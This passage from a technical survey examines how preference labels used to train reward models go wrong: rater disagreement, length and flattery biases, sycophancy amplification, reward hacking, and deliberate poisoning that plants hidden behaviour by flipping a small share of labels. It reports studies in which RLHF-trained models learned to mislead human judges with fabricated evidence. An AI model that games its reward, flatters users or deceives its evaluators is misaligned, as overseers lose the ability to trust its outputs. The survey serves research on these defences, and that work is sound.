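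Yang and colleagues tested the defence on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 30% of the labels flipped. They measured the distance from the clean model using KL divergence, which is zero if two models give every answer the same probability.

| Attack | Comparison method | Soft version | Trim-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips the most influential comparisons | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.018 |
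| Steers the model towards a chosen target | 0.130 | 0.123 | 0.118 |

The first attack flips the same comparisons that the defence removes, which explains the large improvement. Against the second attack, all three methods penalise moving away from the starting model, and trimming adds only a 9% improvement. When the experimenters flipped fewer labels, discarding data and applying the penalty could do more harm than the attack. The guarantee also fails if the developer sets C below the true number of flips.

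### From fixed features to neural networks

Some of these results hold for any reward model because they depend only on the labels: the formula for random flips, the average of the corrected loss, and the example in which six flips reverse a majority.

Most of the regret and error bounds require a score that is linear in known features. A GP meets this condition because its kernel is an inner product of feature vectors. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025) gives near-optimal regret bounds for GPs, but only for uncorrupted comparisons. A neural reward model also meets the condition if the developer freezes the network and trains only the last layer. If the true reward is not exactly linear in the frozen features, the bounds need the extra term for a misspecified model.

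But developers usually train the whole network, so it learns from the labels which answers to treat as similar. False labels can then change the features themselves, whereas a GP's kernel fixes in advance how far a false observation's influence spreads. Trim-K can no longer rely on an influence calculated before training, and Yang and colleagues have run only preliminary tests on small nonlinear models.

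A network also has no exact posterior standard deviation. Uncertainty weighting, wider bounds and pessimism all need a reliable substitute, because a false label would get full weight if the network's uncertainty estimate were too low.

The proofs also become harder. With linear scores, the Bradley–Terry loss has no false minima, and Mandal and colleagues need a similar property for their pessimistic methods. Chowdhury and colleagues' error bound covers neural networks, but it contains a term for the network's curvature that does not shrink with more data, even if every label is correct. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends the theory to several interacting agents.

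### Answers that exploit the reward model

Researchers have also applied max-min methods to the inputs of reward models. StableOpt protects against a shift to an input that is truly worse, but the danger with a reward model is that a language model trained on its scores may learn to give bad answers that the reward model overrates. This problem, called reward hacking, can happen even if every label is correct.

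*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) searches for such answers in advance. It found poor answers that leading reward models scored highly, and adding them to the reward models' training data made later training on the scores more stable and effective. The procedure takes about three times as much compute as standard training. It recognizes overrated answers by disagreement among several reward models, so it can miss an answer that they all overrate.

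*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit. Language models trained with its adversarially trained reward models stayed closer to their starting point and produced better answers than those trained with an ordinary reward model. The language model trained with the most strongly protected reward model won 57.7% of comparisons against the original Llama-3.1-8B and lost 37.3%.

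*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) frames the problem as a max-min game. The language model is trained to produce answers with high scores, while the reward model is trained to lower those scores relative to other answers and still fit the human labels. This is the same pessimism as in the methods for fixed datasets, with the minimum taken over reward functions instead of nearby inputs. If the labels are false, the requirement to fit them also limits how far training can correct the reward model.

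## How human labels go wrong, and whether a budget describes it

A corruption budget for preference labels relies on four assumptions: people's judgments reflect one true reward function; the number of flipped labels is small compared with the number of comparisons, T; the learner knows an upper bound on the number of flips; and this bound holds even as training changes the answers that raters see.

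### Raters who disagree

MultiPref is a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts labeled each pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts gave different labels to 50.1% of the pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, the two groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time (counting ties) and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. These pairs are probably easier than most, so 9.2% is a low estimate for the whole dataset.

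People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten raters repeat a total of 75 comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. We would expect this rate if each choice matched the rater's settled preference 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

Raters often disagreed in the early datasets too. In 2022, the labelers for OpenAI's InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time.

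Raters can disagree without anyone having made a mistake. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that raters preferred different answers in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in a second dataset, HelpSteer2. They read a sample of these pairs and recorded the causes of disagreement, often several for one pair. Different tastes in length contributed to 38% of the sampled MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Prompts with more than one reasonable interpretation contributed to about 20% in each. Errors in the answers, which some raters may have missed or taken less seriously, contributed to 14% and 24%.

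The budget model needs a true function, and with such raters several functions could qualify. Suppose 60% of raters like brief answers and choose the briefer one with probability 0.9, while the other 40% choose it with probability 0.2. Overall, raters choose the briefer answer 62% of the time, which gives it a lead of 0.49 points in a Bradley–Terry model. Its lead would be 2.2 points in the first group alone and −1.4 in the second. No labels are corrupted if the average preference counts as the truth, but if the first group's preference does, the second group's labels are corrupted and C grows with every comparison they make.

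Reward models also tend to hide such splits. Zhang and colleagues trained one on MultiPref's majority labels. On average, it gave the answer it scored higher a 79% probability of winning on pairs where raters agreed, and still 66% on pairs that most raters called a tie.

### Counting wrong labels

Several audits have looked for labels that favour the worse answer. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) checked HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. An AI system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, classified 14.9% of a random sample of training labels as faulty, and 18.4% of a random sample of test labels. Some of the faulty labels ranked harmful instructions above a safe refusal. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a stricter audit that reversed every label that conflicted with a trained reward model, changing 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and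 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. Models trained on the reversed labels did better than models trained on the originals, so the audit probably corrected more labels than it spoiled.

Errors also spread when benchmark makers copy labels from older datasets. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces some wrong labels in seven public benchmarks to such copying. Among the items it checked, 81% of those flagged by a statistical test were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

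If 25% of 10,000 labels are wrong, C is 2,500. The table gives the largest values of C for which the guarantees in earlier sections limit regret over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and taking γ_T = 20 where a guarantee depends on it.

| Guarantee | Largest C or T_c |
|---|---|
| Errors of any size, adaptive centre | 4 |
| Errors of any size, fixed centre | 10 |
| GP-UCB with wider bounds | 22 |
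| Unknown budget, strong adversary | 100 |
| Robust GP Phased Elimination | 112 |
| Weighted comparisons, ten features | 400 |
| Clipped readings with wider bounds | 500 |

Even the largest limit is a fifth of 2,500 and below 920, the number of labels that would flip if experts and crowdworkers differed on 9.2% of the pairs. Collecting more data does not help if the share of wrong labels stays the same. The last three limits grow roughly in proportion to T, but so does the regret they allow.

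The comparison is too harsh in one respect, because an audit counts every label that favours the worse answer, including ordinary Bradley–Terry noise, which does not count towards C. Random flips do count, but at a rate of 25% the learner would only need about four times as many labels.

The retraining experiments suggest that many of the errors in HH-RLHF are fairly harmless. Song and colleagues found 3,873 faulty labels, reversed or deleted them, and retrained a model. Its accuracy on the original test labels rose only from 68.45% to 68.96%. Even a model trained on the uncleaned data agreed with only 41% of the faulty labels, compared with 71% of the clean ones.

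Some of the disagreement may not be noise of this kind. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters should disagree most when two answers are close in quality. Jha sorted the MultiPref pairs by the overall quality gap between the two models that wrote the answers. The experts' majority label differed from the crowdworkers' on 48% of the pairs with the smallest gaps and 51% of those with the largest.

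### Estimating the budget

A developer who does not know C can estimate it by checking a random sample. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), the best audit method needed about 1,400 checks on a set of 30,908 image labels to estimate the error rate, which was 8.09%, to within two percentage points. Two points are 200 labels in 10,000, more than most of the limits in the table, so even a good audit may not show whether a guarantee applies.

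Auditing preferences is harder because there is often no agreed answer to check against. Song and colleagues repeated their test-set audit with AI systems from three companies. Any two agreed on only 60% to 68% of the pairs. Gemini alone confirmed 191 errors, at least two systems confirmed 118, and all three confirmed 38. The estimate of C would differ by a factor of five depending on which standard the developer chose.

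Setting the limit high to be safe can discard correct labels and loosen the worst-case guarantee. Trim-K, the defence by Yang and colleagues, removes as many comparisons as the limit allows the adversary to flip. With a limit of 2,500, it would discard a quarter of a 10,000-label dataset even if every label were correct. Its worst-case bound would then allow the average training gradient to be wrong by up to 83% of the largest gradient any one comparison can have.

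### Errors that raters share

Majority voting reduces independent mistakes. If three raters are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) found a similar rate for hate-speech labels, where an expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of 120 items, and on 96.3% of the items where the crowd was unanimous.

Voting does not remove a bias that most raters share. If each of three raters picks the longer answer 57% of the time, the majority picks it 60% of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that if tiredness or time pressure pushes all raters in the same direction, they will still agree, so a quality check based on agreement will pass their labels.

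**Length.** According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a rule that picks the longer answer reproduces 57.1% of the human labels in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% of those in PRISM, two large preference datasets. Longer answers may also be better, so *JudgmentBench* (2026) tried to separate length from quality by having raters judge 300 pairs again after the worse answer in each was rewritten to reverse which was longer. It estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the amount by which the raters' original preference for the better answers exceeded chance. The paper cautions that this may not all be bias, since length and quality may be linked.

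If length is unrelated to quality in Chatbot Arena, raters' choice probabilities differ from an unbiased judge's by about 0.07 per comparison. Shi and colleagues' measure adds up these gaps, giving a total of about 700 for 10,000 labels. The total doubles when the dataset doubles.

**Confidence and flattery.** Earlier studies cited in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that raters also tend to approve flawed answers that sound assertive. The evidence on flattery is more direct. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one language model different instructions and measured how often it answered factual questions accurately while a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy first scored 81.9%, the version without special instructions 59.6%, and a strongly flattering version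 8.7%.

They then had 200 people discuss policy questions with these versions or a mildly flattering one, and 198 others use them for feedback on emails. Participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and as less trustworthy than the version without special instructions. Extra flattery did not raise the ratings further. Participants rated whole conversations rather than choosing between two answers, so the result does not give an error rate for preference labels, but it suggests that a developer who rewards satisfaction would select against the most accurate version.

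Replacing human raters with AI judges introduces other shared errors. The three judges that Jha tested reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of pairs when the two answers swapped positions. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), judges favoured the answer shown first in every language tested. When human raters called a pair a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. GPT-4o showed a milder preference for long answers in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), picking a long answer over a short one in 248 of the 419 cases where it disagreed with the human choice.

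A judge can also pick up a bias from its prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that when most of the example verdicts in a judge's prompt were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than people's. Prompts with mostly rejections had no comparable effect. Over 10,000 verdicts, that difference would mean 2,000 to 3,000 extra acceptances, nearly all of them errors in the same direction.

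### Errors that grow during training

A strong adversary in the earlier theorems can save its falsifications for the inputs the learner chooses. The theory therefore allows errors to concentrate on the answers that training favours, as long as their total stays below C. But if training produces more of the answers that raters misjudge, and the developer keeps collecting labels on them, the total can grow past any fixed C.

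Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a small bias in the labels becomes a large one in the trained model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(s·r), where r is the answer's score and s is the strength of the training, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees with it 20% of the time. If raters prefer agreement to correction 62% of the time, agreeing answers score 0.49 points higher. With the same labels, the trained model then agrees 40% of the time at s = 2 and more than 80% at s = 6.

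To measure how often agreeing with a user's mistake scores higher than correcting it, Shapira and colleagues added a mistaken user belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the best-scoring answer from increasingly large sets made agreement more common on those prompts but less common on the rest, where it improved accuracy.

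Wen and colleagues tested whether training on approval also makes people worse at judging. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They rewarded answers using a model trained either on general human preferences or on people's verdicts about similar answers. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate the checks that people ran in a pilot study. Then 35 hired readers judged the answers, with up to three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with up to ten minutes for each. Neither group knew which version of the model had produced the work.

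| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

After training, the outputs were hardly more accurate, but the models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read.

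Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the set-up probably explain much of the effect. The training program cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text, and the reward model never saw the passages. The language model therefore had little chance to learn correct answers but could still learn to sound persuasive. When they gave both models the full passages and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training with the general reward model.

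They found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short, but they did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two experiments. They also accept that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say it has done so in real products trained on user feedback. Wen and colleagues' figures therefore show that people can become much worse judges of a system trained without the information it needs, but how much this happens in ordinary training is still uncertain.

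### Deliberately altered data

Experiments show that falsifying a small share of preference data can change a model's behaviour. In *RLHFPoison* (2023), an attack meant to make a model write longer answers had no effect when it altered 1% of the labels but worked at 3%. *SAFER* (2025) reviews two later attacks. One planted hidden harmful behaviour by altering 0.5% of the data, and the other manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of the labels, which would be 30 labels in a dataset of 10,000 comparisons.

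The damage varies greatly between models. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) altered 3% of HH-RLHF so that models trained on it would mention a chosen company or political topic in response to certain prompts. Averaged over four such targets, mentions rose by less than 1 percentage point in one model and by 82 in another. Larger models were not reliably safer. The increase was smaller in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 than in the 7-billion version (12 points against 67), but larger in the 14-billion version of Qwen 2.5 than in the 7-billion version (78 against 31). On other prompts, most of the altered models behaved almost exactly like clean ones, so a test of average quality would probably miss the change.

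These results are usually stated as shares of the dataset, and theory supports this for one kind of attack. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that the number of false comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. A larger dataset therefore helps against an attacker who can add only a fixed number of comparisons, but not against one who controls a fixed share of the raters.

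Filtering out the false labels has worked poorly. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested statistical detectors on poisoned preferences between images. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of clean pairs, the detectors caught at most 8.6% of the poisoned ones. With 300 poisoned pairs among 10,000, a detector at that setting would catch at most about 26 of them and discard 485 clean pairs. The paper also notes that most robust training methods are designed for random noise. They can weaken the effect of deliberate falsification, but the reward model still learns the false ordering, and later training on its scores amplifies that error.

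Trim-K avoids the problem of detection, but it helps most when the attacker flips the most influential comparisons.

### Where a budget fits

The budget model describes some faults well. A few malicious raters, a batch of spam or an import error that swaps two columns can each produce wrong labels in any pattern, but only a limited number of wrong labels. A developer can enforce the limit by capping the number of labels per account. If the cap is 20 and at most five malicious accounts get past the checks, C is at most 100 however many comparisons the honest raters add, which is within several of the limits in the table.

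Ordinary quality control removes much of this kind of error before training. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgments because the rater had failed an attention check, left a pair incomplete or behaved abnormally in some other way. The errors that remain are closer to those of the theory's adversary, since a careful attacker passes such checks. A small number of corrupted labels is no protection by itself, as the attack that flipped 0.3% of the labels shows. The developer still has to use an algorithm with a guarantee, and most of those guarantees assume fixed features.

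### Repairing the labels or the model

One response to the larger errors is to relabel. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that AI labeling guided by people agreed better with trusted labels than labeling by people or AI alone. Clearer instructions help too. After *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) improved the instructions for its experts, who were paid $250 an hour, all three agreed on whether an answer was correct 75% of the time, up from 61%. Relabeling lowers C most where a correct answer exists. Where experts differ in taste, as in half of the MultiPref pairs, it mainly replaces one group's preferences with another's.

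Models that allow for differences between raters address that case. Zhang and colleagues had their reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, which made it much better at distinguishing pairs that raters disagreed about from pairs they agreed on. *PrefMoE* (2026) describes a reward model whose specialized parts can learn different kinds of preference. On simulated movement tasks, it did about as well as a single shared model with 10 raters but clearly better with 100. A filter designed to remove individual bad labels gave little protection as the number of raters grew, because the labels were sincere. Such models do not assume a single true function, so the developer still has to decide whose preferences the trained system should follow.

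A shared bias can instead be treated as a small error in every label. With the 0.07 length bias from Chatbot Arena and 10,000 labels, the total budget is 700, and GP-UCB with wider bounds has a corruption term of about 313,000, which makes its regret bound useless. The per-round version, which limits the error in each label to ε, gives a term of about 3,100, ignoring constants and the conversion from probabilities to scores. But 0.07 is an average, and ε has to cover the worst pair. At ε = 0.3, the term is about 13,400 and the bound is useless again. No algorithm that relies on the same labels can avoid regret of order εT when the bias is lasting and differs between answers.

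Removing the bias therefore requires information from outside the labels. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from making agreement more common when users are wrong. They have not tested this penalty in training, and it requires a detector for answers that endorse a false belief.

Correcting one known bias can also increase other errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments by Bu and colleagues with two methods of reducing the link between answer length and reward. Both methods lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.
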